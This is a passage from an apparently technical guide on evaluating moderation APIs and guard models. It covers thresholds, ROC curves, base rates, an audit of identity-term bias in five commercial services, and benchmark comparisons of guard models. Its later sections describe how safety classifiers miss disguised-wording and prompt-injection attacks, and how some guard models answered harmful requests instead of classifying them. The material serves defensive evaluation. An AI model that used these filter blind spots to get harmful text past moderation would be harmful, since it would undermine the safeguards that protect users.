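|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 80% | 20% |
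| 0.10 | 100% | 20% |
| 0.00 | 100% | 100% |

The tester plots each row as a point, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical. Joining the points gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Here it rises to a detection rate of 80%, moves right to a false-positive rate of 20%, rises to 100%, then runs along the top of the plot.

The area under the curve (AUC) summarises how well the scores separate harmful from harmless texts. In this example it is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.96. The formula in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reaches the same number by comparing every harmful text with every harmless one:

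AUC = (pairs in which the harmful text has the higher score) / (all pairs of one harmful and one harmless text)

Five harmful and five harmless probes make 25 pairs. Only one pair, F and E, is in the wrong order, so the area is 24/25, or 0.96. Random scores would give about 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

A threshold of 0.25 looks best here, but a threshold chosen on one set of probes usually performs somewhat worse on new ones. The tester should measure the threshold's error rates on a second set, as they would when checking a suspected blind spot.

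### Good ranking, bad decisions

The invented service ranks texts almost perfectly, yet it misses four of the five harmful ones at a threshold of 0.5. The area doesn't reflect these misses because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the table would leave the area at 0.96, but the filter would then catch none of the harmful texts at 0.5.

A guard model's measured performance can depend on the threshold. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, measured the F1 scores of three models at different thresholds. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flags that are correct. For ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3, F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1, so a comparison at the usual 0.5 would have understated their performance. The threshold made little difference for the third model, a general-purpose LLM.

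Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how much the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold can change while the ranking stays good. They studied simple classifiers that read a language model's internal states, and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the language model with a related version without changing the classifier or threshold. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the area under the curve, which measures ranking, never changed by more than 0.0058. In the nine comparisons of the study's first phase, choosing a new threshold from stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to about 1% without any new labels. Moderation API scores may shift more or less than the scores of these classifiers, but the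 area under the curve would not reveal that shift either.

A developer therefore can't use published areas under the curve to predict how a service will perform at its default setting. OpenAI gives a related measure, the area under the curve of precision against detection rate, which in its 2024 tests ranged from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. That measure also depends on how common harmful texts were in the test set, so the gap between the two categories is hard to interpret.

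For some models, adjusting the threshold has almost no effect because nearly all the scores are at the extremes. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. When false positives were limited to 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its detection rate. The paper argues for a faster guard without the reasoning step, but any model with such extreme scores would have the same problem.

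### Labels with more than two grades

A guard model's labels can also let a deployer choose how strict to be. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a guard model from Alibaba that labels texts safe, controversial or unsafe. "Controversial" means that whether the text is harmful depends on the context or could reasonably be judged differently for different applications. Strict mode counts controversial texts as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. The deployer can therefore choose between two points on the ROC curve.

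The team had few examples of controversial texts, so it created the label from disagreements between models. It split the training data in half and trained two models on each half, one inclined to flag texts and the other to pass them. Each pair then labelled the half it had not been trained on, and the team labelled a text controversial if the two models disagreed. The label therefore marks texts near the boundary these models learned, which may not be the texts that people would disagree about.

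The better mode varied with the benchmark. These are F1 scores, out of 100, for the largest version on four sets of English prompts:

| Benchmark | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |

The people who labelled these benchmarks evidently drew the line in different places. The Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0 over seven benchmarks, but that figure uses the better mode for each benchmark. Either mode alone averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a competitor, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. A deployer has to pick one mode before knowing how users' requests compare with the benchmarks, so 86 is the fairer figure. With some labelled requests from the application, the deployer could choose the better mode for it. The deployer could also send controversial texts to a human reviewer if there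 are few enough of them.

### When harmful requests are rare

In the first section's invented test, one request in 100 was harmful and about 85% of flags were wrong. When harmful requests are rarer, the share of wrong flags can be even higher, despite a more accurate filter. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and that a filter has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 95 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so about 91% of its 1,094 flags are wrong.

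In general, if a share h of requests is harmful, the detection rate is d and the false-positive rate is f, then

share of flags that are right = hd / (hd + (1 − h)f).

Improving detection barely helps here, because even a filter that caught all 100 harmful requests would raise the share of correct flags only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Halving the false-positive rate instead would raise it to 16%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, and confirming a rate that low takes about 3,000 harmless probes without a false alarm. Flags that are correct one time in eleven may still be useful for choosing which conversations a person should review, but it would be indefensible to suspend accounts because of them.

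The same calculation changes how to interpret the study described earlier, in which Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, compared the input filters of three cloud platforms. Palo Alto Networks is a security company that sells products for protecting AI systems. The last column applies the study's rates to traffic with 100 harmful requests in 100,000.

| Platform | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | Flags that would be right |
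|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.8% | 0.1% | about 35% |
| 2 | 91.1% | 0.6% | about 13% |
| 3 | 92.7% | 13.1% | under 1% |

Platform 3 blocked two more harmful prompts than Platform 2, a difference that could easily be chance. It also blocked over twenty times as many harmless ones. Platform 1's false-positive rate comes from a single blocked prompt, so its 35% could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 75%.

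The study does not show that Platform 3 has the worst classifier, because it used only the strictest settings and so gives one point on each of three curves. A less strict setting might bring Platform 3 close to Platform 2, or it might make Platform 3 miss most of what it now detects. Finding out would require testing a range of settings.

### Letting costs set the threshold

A threshold is a decision about which errors are worth accepting. Let M be the cost of missing a harmful text and F the cost of blocking a harmless one. If a text has probability p of being harmful, letting it through costs p × M on average and blocking it costs (1 − p) × F. Blocking is cheaper when

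p > F / (F + M).

If missing a harmful text is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the application should block texts that are more likely than not to be harmful. If a miss is 100 times as bad, it should block any text with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful. A post on an engineer's blog, tianpan.co (2026), suggests a ratio of 100 to 1 for a children's education platform and closer to 1 to 1 for a legal research tool. These ratios are illustrative, and using the first would mean blocking a great many harmless questions from children.

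The formula works only if the score is a true probability, so that about 80% of texts with a score of 0.8 are harmful. Such scores are called well calibrated, but a provider's "confidence" scores may not be. A developer can check by grouping probes by score and comparing each group's average score with the share of its probes that are harmful. The check is valid only if the mix of harmful and harmless probes resembles real traffic.

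It's often easier to skip the probabilities and compare the costs of a few thresholds directly. Here are three invented options for the same 100,000 requests:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 20 | 100 |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 5 | 999 |
| Low | 99% | 5% | 1 | 4,995 |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches 15 more harmful requests and wrongly flags 899 more harmless ones. The change is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 60 times as bad as a false alarm. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches four more harmful requests and adds 3,996 false alarms, so a miss would have to be about 1,000 times as bad. On a benchmark with 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts, the same move would catch four more harmful texts and add only four false alarms, so the two thresholds would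 look equally good if both errors counted equally. A threshold chosen for its score on a balanced benchmark can therefore be far too strict for real use.

Many developers can't quantify either cost, so they limit the false positive rate instead. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) allowed at most 3% false positives and chose the threshold with the lowest cost within that limit. That threshold, 0.42, gave 2.7% false positives and 2.0% misses on the development data. A 3% limit may suit a narrow system with little traffic, but a busy service would need a lower one.

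An application can also use two thresholds, blocking the highest scores and sending those in the middle to a person. The reviewers' workload then depends on how many cases fall in the middle band, which may change with the kind of text. *UniGuard* (2026) tested a guard model that decided only the cases it was confident enough about and passed the rest to a person or a stronger model. The researchers chose the confidence threshold on development data, requiring the model to decide at least 80% of cases itself. On three unfamiliar benchmarks, a version without the study's calibration method decided only 34% to 42%, so more than half of the cases would have gone to review.

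*ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for AI systems in hospitals, describes how to set a threshold on live traffic. The system first runs in shadow mode, which only records verdicts, like Amazon's detect mode. After a few hundred cases (a working minimum that nobody has validated), clinicians who didn't write the rules judge a sample. It includes extra cases near the threshold, where a small adjustment changes the verdict, so the raw error rate is misleading unless the tester reweights the cases. The person responsible for the rules then weighs the burden of alerts against the misses, chooses a threshold and records the reason. If staff later receive too many alerts, the system returns to shadow mode until clinicians have judged a new sample.

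## Auditing commercial moderation APIs with controlled changes to the text

Adjusting a threshold can't fix a score that depends on the wrong words. If a service gives a high score to every mention of Muslims, a harmless comment about Ramadan may score higher than an abusive comment that names no group. Any threshold low enough to catch the abusive comment will also block the harmless one. An outside tester can look for this error by changing one word at a time and comparing the scores.

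In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) used this method and ordinary error rates to audit five commercial services: OpenAI's moderation API, Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, and Perspective, which HateCheck had tested in 2020. They sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024 and saw only the scores the services returned. The audit covered text about eight groups: women and Asian, Black, disabled, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQIA+ and Muslim people.

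### Error rates on four datasets

The first experiment used four public datasets. Civil Comments and HateXplain consist mostly of explicit hate speech and harmless comments, and the texts in Civil Comments are longer. SBIC and ToxiGen focus on implicit hate speech, which expresses contempt for a group without slurs, threats or open abuse, for instance through stereotypes or sarcasm. SBIC contains real posts, while a language model wrote much of ToxiGen.

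Each service has its own categories, so the researchers chose the ones that best matched each dataset and used the highest score among them. This table gives the miss rate followed by the false-positive rate:

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 20% / 44% | 25% / 13% | 52% / 7% |
| Google | 2% / 58% | 4% / 77% | 22% / 50% | 36% / 39% |
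| Microsoft | 28% / 20% | 10% / 61% | 42% / 32% | 64% / 16% |
| OpenAI | 26% / 17% | 9% / 41% | 53% / 9% | 56% / 3% (corrected) |
| Perspective | 21% / 3% | 21% / 42% | 55% / 22% | 75% / 1% |

Every service missed more hate on ToxiGen than on either explicit dataset, and four of the five missed more than half of it. Google missed the least, but it also flagged 39% of ToxiGen's harmless sentences and most of the harmless texts in the explicit datasets.

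The published error rates for OpenAI on ToxiGen, 5.6% false positives and 33.2% misses, are inconsistent with the published accuracy of 70.3%. When half of the texts are hateful, accuracy is 100% minus the average of the two error rates, which would be 80.6% here. *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024), an earlier version of the audit, reports 33.2% false positives and 56.0% misses, which would make the accuracy only 55.4%. If 33.2 is a misprint for 3.32, the accuracy comes to 70.3% and the F1 score, averaged over hateful and harmless texts, comes to 68.1%, which are exactly the values both papers print. OpenAI's service therefore probably missed 56% of the hateful texts, which puts it third among the five services. With the published 33.2%, it would have come first.

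Perspective's scores on ToxiGen were useful, but the threshold applied to them was poor. The area under its ROC curve was 82.9%, second only to OpenAI's. Yet its accuracy was 61.6%, slightly below Google's, even though Google's area under the curve was only 65.0%. At the audit's threshold, Perspective flagged just 1.2% of harmless sentences but missed 75.4% of hateful ones.

The area under the ROC curve, 0.829, shows that a better threshold existed. Let J be the largest difference between the detection rate and the false-positive rate at any threshold. The area can't exceed 1 − (1 − J)²/2, so J must be at least 0.415. On balanced data the best accuracy is (1 + J)/2, or at least 71%, nine points above the measured accuracy. Perspective returns scores without a yes-or-no flag, so the miss rate also depends on the threshold the auditors chose (apparently the conventional 0.5). But a lower threshold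 would have flagged more harmless posts on HateXplain, where Perspective was already flagging 42% of them. A developer whose users write both kinds of text would have to accept more misses or more false positives.

The researchers also measured how well each service ranked texts about each group. For every group, they built a sample in which half the texts were about that group and half were drawn at random from the whole dataset, then calculated the area under the curve (AUC). On ToxiGen, Google's AUC was 49% for text about Jewish people and 41% for text about disabled people, no better than guessing. Google flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, only half of which were hateful, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

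Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the services consistently did best on text about women, but OpenAI's area under the curve for women on ToxiGen (82%) was its lowest for any group. That exception is uncertain, because ToxiGen has only 202 sentences about women. Comparisons between groups also assume that the texts about each group are equally difficult. If a dataset contains more borderline sentences about Muslims than about women, a fair service will seem biased.

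### Swapping one identity term

The second experiment avoids that assumption by comparing each sentence with an edited copy of itself. The method, perturbation sensitivity analysis, comes from Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*. Hartmann and colleagues listed 34 terms for the eight groups and paired each with a term for a dominant group, such as "Muslim" with "Christian" or "gay" with "straight". They then calculated a counterfactual token fairness score for each sentence:

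fairness score = s(sentence with the dominant group's term) − s(sentence with the marginalised group's term)

Here s is the hate score that the service returns. A negative result means that the marginalised group's term raised the score. These examples from the paper use scores averaged over the services:

| Sentence | Score | Edited copy | Score | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being Muslim is fun | 0.42 | Being Christian is fun | 0.36 | −0.06 |
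| Being Asian is fun | 0.21 | Being White is fun | 0.33 | +0.12 |

If one service gave the scores in the first row, a threshold of 0.5 would let both sentences through, while a threshold of 0.4 would block only the one about Muslims. A small difference between two scores changes the outcome only when the threshold lies between them, but with many users this can happen often. Prabhakaran and colleagues replaced pronouns with well-known people's names and found that average toxicity scores rose by a little over 0.03 at most. They still estimated that at any given threshold, 10% to 40% of the sentences labelled toxic could change label.

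Hartmann and colleagues applied the swaps to 25,738 pairs of short template sentences and 9,190 pairs of real posts. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores of every service in every sample. The average fairness score for "gay" was −0.24, against −0.05 for the broader label. Terms for Latino people usually lowered the score. Amazon had the largest gaps for Muslim and Jewish terms, though these disappeared in hateful sentences. OpenAI had the smallest gaps overall. For most services the gaps were wider in harmless sentences, probably because a very abusive sentence already scores close to the maximum, so one more word can't raise it much.

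These swaps are better evidence than group error rates that a service relies on identity terms. Only the term changes, so the difference in score must come from the term and its fit with the rest of the sentence. The difference is a mistake only if both versions deserve the same verdict, as they do with "Being Muslim is fun". But one real post repeats the conspiracy theory that Jews run the government, and the edited copy makes the same claim about Christians. The edit removes a familiar antisemitic accusation, so a lower score is reasonable. Other swaps change more than the group, such as replacing "disabilities" with "abilities".

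The evidence is also thinner than it looks from the totals. The 25,738 template pairs come from 1,514 sentences, each repeated with 17 terms, none of which concerns disability. About 85% of the real posts were hateful. Only 45 of the real posts mentioned Latino people, which leaves about 11 harmless ones for that comparison.

Test sentences can also miss a bias that appears in slightly different wording. *Double Perturbation* (2021) addresses this by averaging the difference over many small variations of each original sentence, which revealed hidden bias. But differences in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so a tester should look at their spread as well as the mean.

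Swaps also can't measure accuracy, since a service that gave every text a score of 0.9 would have a perfect fairness score of zero. And they can't test how a service handles implicit hate that contains none of the listed terms, which is the kind of text the services missed most in the first experiment.

### Estimating each word's contribution

Words other than identity terms could also cause errors. In the third experiment, Hartmann and colleagues used Shapley values to estimate how much each word raised or lowered the score. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Here they divide the score among the words.

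The tester hides all the words, then reveals them one by one and notes how much the score changes each time. The change depends on the order, so a word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. For word i in a text of n words,

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

The sum covers every set S of words that doesn't include i. The score when only the words in S are visible is f(S), and |S| is the number of words in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before i.

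Take the two-word text "Jewish bakery", with invented scores:

| Visible words | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.02 |
| Jewish | 0.20 |
| bakery | 0.01 |
| Jewish bakery | 0.15 |

"Jewish" adds 0.18 to the score if it comes first and 0.14 if it follows "bakery", so its value is the average, 0.16. "Bakery" lowers the score by 0.01 if it comes first and by 0.05 if it follows "Jewish", so its value is −0.03. The two values add up to 0.13, the difference between the scores of the complete text and the empty one. In this example, the mention of a group accounts for more than the whole increase.

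The number of versions doubles with each word, so a two-word text has four, while an 18-word sentence, the average length in ToxiGen, has 262,144. Testers therefore estimate the values from a sample of versions, using a method called SHAP. Even so, the experiment took more than a million queries, and querying two of the services took two weeks of continuous requests. To save queries, the researchers analysed only the texts in ToxiGen and HateXplain that the services had classified wrongly.

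Identity terms contributed heavily to the false alarms. For OpenAI on ToxiGen, the five strongest groups of words included "gay", "Chinese", "Muslim" and "Christians". For Google, 26 of the top 50 were identity terms. Microsoft's top five on the same dataset included words such as "dumb" and "crap" but no identity terms, though these did appear on HateXplain. When the services missed hateful text, the words that lowered the score were mostly ordinary or positive. The classifiers apparently reacted to the friendly words and missed the sentence's hostile meaning.

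The analysis doesn't show how often reliance on identity terms leads to the right answer, because the researchers left out the texts that the services classified correctly. "Muslim" may raise the score just as much in a sentence that is hateful. Hiding words also creates broken sentences that the services probably rarely receive in normal use, so the scores for those sentences may be unreliable.

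### A possible explanation for Google's results

Hartmann and colleagues find Google's results in the three experiments hard to reconcile. Google's API flagged nearly all the harmless ToxiGen sentences about some groups, yet replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" made little difference to its scores. The researchers suggest that related words such as "Islam" may explain the discrepancy.

The categories they list for Google suggest another explanation. They include "Toxic" and "Insult", but also "Religion & belief", "Health", "Finance" and "Firearms & weapons", which sound like subjects rather than kinds of abuse. If the auditors' highest score sometimes came from one of these subject categories, any sentence about Judaism and many about disability could count as flagged for hate. Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" would have little effect, because both sentences are about religion. Scores from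 these categories would also explain why "tax" and "weapon" were among the words that contributed most to Google's false alarms.

Both papers report evidence against this, as Google's high false-positive rate persisted with different combinations of categories. *Watching the Watchers* also acknowledges that it can't entirely rule out an error of its own. The question matters to anyone using the service because the remedy might be as simple as ignoring four categories.

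The swap method compares two groups, so it can't detect a service that is equally biased against both. A tester could add a third version that mentions no group, such as "Being outdoors is fun".

### What kinds of text the services got wrong

Two of the researchers read a random 5% of the errors (928 false alarms and 1,086 misses) and assigned each to a class to find out what they had in common. Counter-speech is text that criticises someone else's hateful statement. Reclaimed words are former insults that members of a group use for themselves.

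| Class of error | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of false alarms** | | | | | |
| neutral mention of a group | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| description of a hateful topic without endorsement | 16% | 35% | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| counter-speech | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| reclaimed word | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| **Share of misses** | | | | | |
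| implicit hate | 23% | 24% | 28% | 19% | 24% |

These are shares of errors, so they don't show how often a service flags counter-speech in general. HateCheck is better for that because its counter-speech tests also count the statements that a service correctly passes. The classes also depend partly on the Shapley analysis, because the coders looked at the highlighted words when they classified each text. If only the identity term stood out in a neutral sentence, they recorded a neutral mention. The high share of neutral mentions therefore isn't separate proof that identity terms caused the errors.

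Implicit hate is a blind spot for more than the five services in the audit. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), which tested automatic moderation on the streaming platform Twitch, found that the strictest setting flagged 22% of hateful messages overall but only 6.8% of those in two implicit-hate datasets. The paper concluded that the filter relied heavily on slurs.

### How labels and datasets affect the rates

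The coders often disagreed with the datasets' labels. Depending on the service, they considered 7% to 12% of the supposed misses harmless and were unsure about another 12% to 18%. For OpenAI, about 30% of the misses were doubtful. If 12% of its misses on ToxiGen were harmless and all the other labels were right, its miss rate on that dataset would fall from 56% to about 53%. The implicit-hate finding would still hold after that correction, but comparisons between services with similar rates might not.

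Moderation services may also respond differently to ToxiGen's text because a machine wrote it. *HateBench* (2025) found that detectors performed worse on hate speech from newer language models, so results on ToxiGen, which dates from 2022, may overstate how well the services detect machine-written hate today. SBIC is a useful check because its posts are real. OpenAI and Perspective also missed more than half of the hate in SBIC, but Amazon missed 25%, compared with 52% in ToxiGen. Amazon's difficulty with ToxiGen may have as much to do with the synthetic text as with implicit hate.

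The gap between explicit and implicit hate may also partly reflect the services' training data. Jigsaw, which runs Perspective, published the Civil Comments dataset. Perspective's area under the curve was 97.2% on that dataset and between 70.2% and 82.9% on the other three. *Watching the Watchers* suggests that Amazon trained its service on the same comments. If so, the low error rates on Civil Comments are misleading, and both services would probably do worse on new explicit hate.

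The datasets also differ from everyday traffic because they contain many sentences about marginalised groups, which gives identity terms more chances to cause false alarms. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined tweets in several languages and found that false alarms came mainly from profane or aggressive posts that didn't target a protected group. Such posts made up 38% of the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores. An application with ordinary users may therefore see more false alarms from swearing than from neutral mentions of a group, though false alarms on neutral mentions do more damage to the groups concerned.

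The 2024 study can't settle these doubts because it isn't an independent replication. It covered the same services except Perspective, used the MegaSpeech dataset instead of SBIC, and omitted Shapley values. It reached similar conclusions about implicit hate and LGBTQ+ terms, but its error rates for ToxiGen and for Jigsaw's comments are almost identical to those in the 2025 paper, apart from the OpenAI misprint. Both papers also report 9,190 pairs of real sentences, which are attributed to MegaSpeech in one and HateXplain in the other, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong.

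In nearly every row of the 2024 paper, the area under the curve equals the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless texts passed, because it was calculated from yes-or-no flags instead of scores. It therefore doesn't measure how well an API ranks texts at other thresholds. For Amazon on Jigsaw's comments, the 2024 paper gives 92.2%, while the 2025 paper gives 97.4%.

### Replacement services and later audits

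The rates above describe services as they were in 2024, and at least two of the five have newer versions. OpenAI replaced its text-only model with omni-moderation, which *A Comparative Benchmark of a Moroccan Darija Toxicity Detection Model* (2025) describes as based on GPT-4o. Microsoft now offers Azure AI Content Safety, and Perspective is closing. Amazon did not disclose a model version or date at the time of the audit, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the model behind Comprehend has changed. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025), a later audit, found serious weaknesses when its researchers slightly altered texts, but it also tested an older OpenAI model. The researchers caution that some of their alterations may have changed how harmful the text was.

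In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested newer systems, including omni-moderation and Mistral's moderation service, by swapping words. They put 125 group names into the same hateful sentence patterns, which gave 7,668 sentences per group. Mistral's average score was 0.943 and Perspective's was 0.514. They take such gaps as evidence that the choice of system determines the outcome. But average scores can't establish that, because a score of 0.5 may mean different things in two services, and a developer could set a different threshold for each.

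Comparing groups within one service is safer. For the same hateful phrases, OpenAI's average was 0.814 when the target was Christians and 0.417 when it was "woke people". Part of this gap may be intentional, since OpenAI's definition of hate covers religion but doesn't mention political views. A developer whose policy protects people from abuse over their politics should test for such abuse separately.

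Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested newer systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs that are sometimes reclaimed. At least five members of the affected community labeled each post. Omni-moderation gave high hate or harassment scores to many posts that most labelers considered reclaimed, and hate scores close to zero to many derogatory posts. The study also reports written explanations from omni-moderation, but OpenAI's service returns only flags and scores, so the score comparison is the study's most reliable evidence about that service.

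Even that comparison is somewhat unfair to omni-moderation, because the survey told annotators to suppose that the author belonged to the group, and a moderation API that receives only the post doesn't have that information. The same words from an outsider could be an insult, so a high score may be a reasonable response to missing context. Hartmann and colleagues recommend research on giving moderation systems more context, including the sender, the recipient and the topic of the discussion. A tester could measure the effect of such context by sending each post with and without a sentence about who wrote it.

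## Comparing guard models, and testing them on unfamiliar text

Developers can run a guard model or ask a general-purpose model to judge each text if they want to keep one version fixed or enforce a policy that a moderation API's categories don't cover. Published comparisons of these options disagree widely. For example, Qwen3Guard detected 95% of harmful requests in one study and about a third of newly written harmful requests in another. Much of the disagreement comes from the researchers' choice of texts.

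### How a guard model reaches a verdict

Developers usually make a guard model by further training an existing language model on texts labelled safe or unsafe. For each check, the application puts the text into a fixed template, often with a list of harm categories. The model then generates its verdict one token at a time. Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe", followed by a category code if the text is unsafe. WildGuard, from the research institute Allen AI, outputs "yes" or "no" to indicate whether a request is harmful.

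Before writing a token, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write. Chu and colleagues used the probability p of Llama Guard's first token to calculate a score:

score = p if the token is "unsafe", and 1 − p if the token is "safe".

If the model writes "safe" with a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.2. An application that reads only the word in effect uses a threshold of about 0.5, but one that reads the probability can choose its own. Kang and colleagues chose not to use such scores to compare 19 guardrails because they saw no clear evidence that the probabilities are calibrated. A tester can still try different thresholds on the scores.

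Most guard models learn a fixed set of categories during training, and *SafePyramid* notes that this makes them less suitable for enforcing someone else's policy. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes without a ready-made template, and the developer has to supply the policy.

A general-purpose model can act as a judge without special training. The developer writes an instruction that asks whether a text is harmful, and can change the policy by editing the instruction. Small changes to the instruction can have large effects. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) gave a small Llama model four instructions for detecting prompt injection, in which an outside text such as an email contains commands aimed at the model. With the simplest instruction, the judge detected 11% of the attacks and flagged 1.4% of harmless texts. When the instruction told it to act as a security analyst, it detected 93%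 but flagged 18.9% of harmless texts, including 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset. A fifth instruction asked for reasoning before the verdict, but the judge always ran out of space on the attack texts before reaching a verdict.

Young (2025) tested ten guard models in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* and found that two sometimes answered the user's request instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its replies and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Young warns that the guard then becomes a source of harmful text. This is a danger only if the application shows the guard's output to users, which it has no reason to do when it uses the guard as a filter.

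A more practical problem is how the application should treat a guard model's reply that it can't interpret. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B correctly blocked 49.9% of harmful prompts and let 12.5% through, which apparently leaves 37.6% without a usable verdict. Blocking all prompts without a usable verdict, rather than letting them through, would raise the effective detection rate from 49.9% to 87.5%, but it would also raise the false-positive rate from about 26% to 34%.

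### BELLS-O on ordinary requests

Of the 33 systems in BELLS-O, Waibl and colleagues tested 24 on ordinary harmful and harmless requests. No system detected significantly more harmful requests than these three:

| System | Type | Requests: detected / false positives | Answers: detected / false positives | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict mode | guard model | 94.9% / 0.0% | 95.8% / 0.0% | 0.19 s |
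| gpt-oss-120b | general model | 93.5% / 0.3% | 94.6% / 0.2% | 0.72 s |
| ministral-3b-2512 | general model | 92.9% / 1.7% | 96.1% / 6.9% | 0.43 s |

Two other guard models, Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B (93.1%) and PolyGuard-Qwen (92.9%), detected about as many harmful requests as ministral-3b-2512, but they were significantly behind Qwen3Guard and ministral-3b-2512 was not. This can happen because the researchers used a paired test, which considers only the texts on which two systems disagree. Suppose one system detects 20 more texts than another. If it detected 25 that the other missed and missed 5 that the other detected, its lead is unlikely to be due to chance. If those numbers are 50 and 30, the lead is not significant after correcting for ten comparisons.

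ministral-3b-2512 detected the largest share of harmful answers, but it also flagged 6.9% of the harmless ones. Qwen3Guard ranked second, detecting almost as many harmful answers, and flagged no harmless ones, so it is the better choice.

The median specialised system was about five times as fast as the median general model, partly because the researchers ran many of the specialised systems on their own hardware, with no network delays counted, but reached most of the general models over the internet. Among systems reached over the internet, the specialised ones were about three times as fast.

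Costs depend even more on the setup. Qwen3Guard cost 12.9 cents per 1,000 requests when it handled them one at a time, twice as much as gpt-oss-120b. Handling many requests together reduced this to 0.4 cents. A busy service could therefore save money with the guard model, while a small one might pay less for the general model.

### Suspicious wording and harmful intent

Waibl and colleagues also tested 19 systems on requests in disguised wording. The specialised systems this time were five detectors built to recognise attacks on language models, not the guard models that had led on ordinary requests. The specialised detectors had a median false-positive rate of 50.4% on harmless requests in the same suspicious-looking wording, compared with 14.2% for the general models. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught 95.3% of the harmful requests but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones.

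The researchers suggest that the specialised detectors respond to the form of a request, while general models respond more to its intent. Fomin's results support this. A detector from Protect AI flagged 73.6% of disguised harmful requests but none of the plainly harmful ones. Another from deepset flagged nearly all attacks of every kind, but also 82.4% of harmless texts.

As expected, detectors that react to form do well when the form itself is the problem. A detector called PIGuard caught 92.1% of prompt injection attacks and flagged only 0.3% of harmless texts, while no general model caught more than 69.2% of them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the general models, because their instruction was about harm and didn't mention injection.

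BELLS-O counts a flag on a harmless but suspicious-looking request as an error, though whether it is one depends on the policy. A bank might be content to block such requests, since few customers have a reason to write them, but a service for novelists or programmers that did so would block many legitimate users.

The 50.4% is also less precise than it looks. In one of the four datasets, the harmless texts are all rewordings of a single request, several hundred in total, so the false-positive rates on that dataset largely reflect how each detector treats that request. All five detectors had average false-positive rates above 25%, but Meta's Prompt Guard 2 exceeded 25% only because of this dataset.

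To check a detector for this fault, a developer can write the same harmful and harmless requests in plain and unusual wording. A detector that reacts to wording will flag many more of the unusually worded requests, among both the harmful and the harmless ones.

Switching to a newer or larger general model mostly reduced false positives. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of the harmless requests, compared with 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, but their detection rates were almost the same (77.7% and 76.6%). A larger Ministral model had a third of the smaller one's false-positive rate, but its detection rate was six points lower. The median system detected only 11.6% of the most difficult class of disguised text.

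### Fourteen guard models on 79,331 texts

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) report much worse results in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*. They tested 14 open guard models on 79,331 texts from four public datasets, and 55% of the texts were harmful. Five of the results are below. The false-positive rates are calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures, though its charts show different values for most models.

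| Model | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Detection on HarmBench | Detection on RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 84% | 46% | 100% | 80% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 77% | 31% | 99% | 73% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 69% | 25% | 99% | 62% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 33% | 11% | 92% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 25% | 7% | 81% | 20% |

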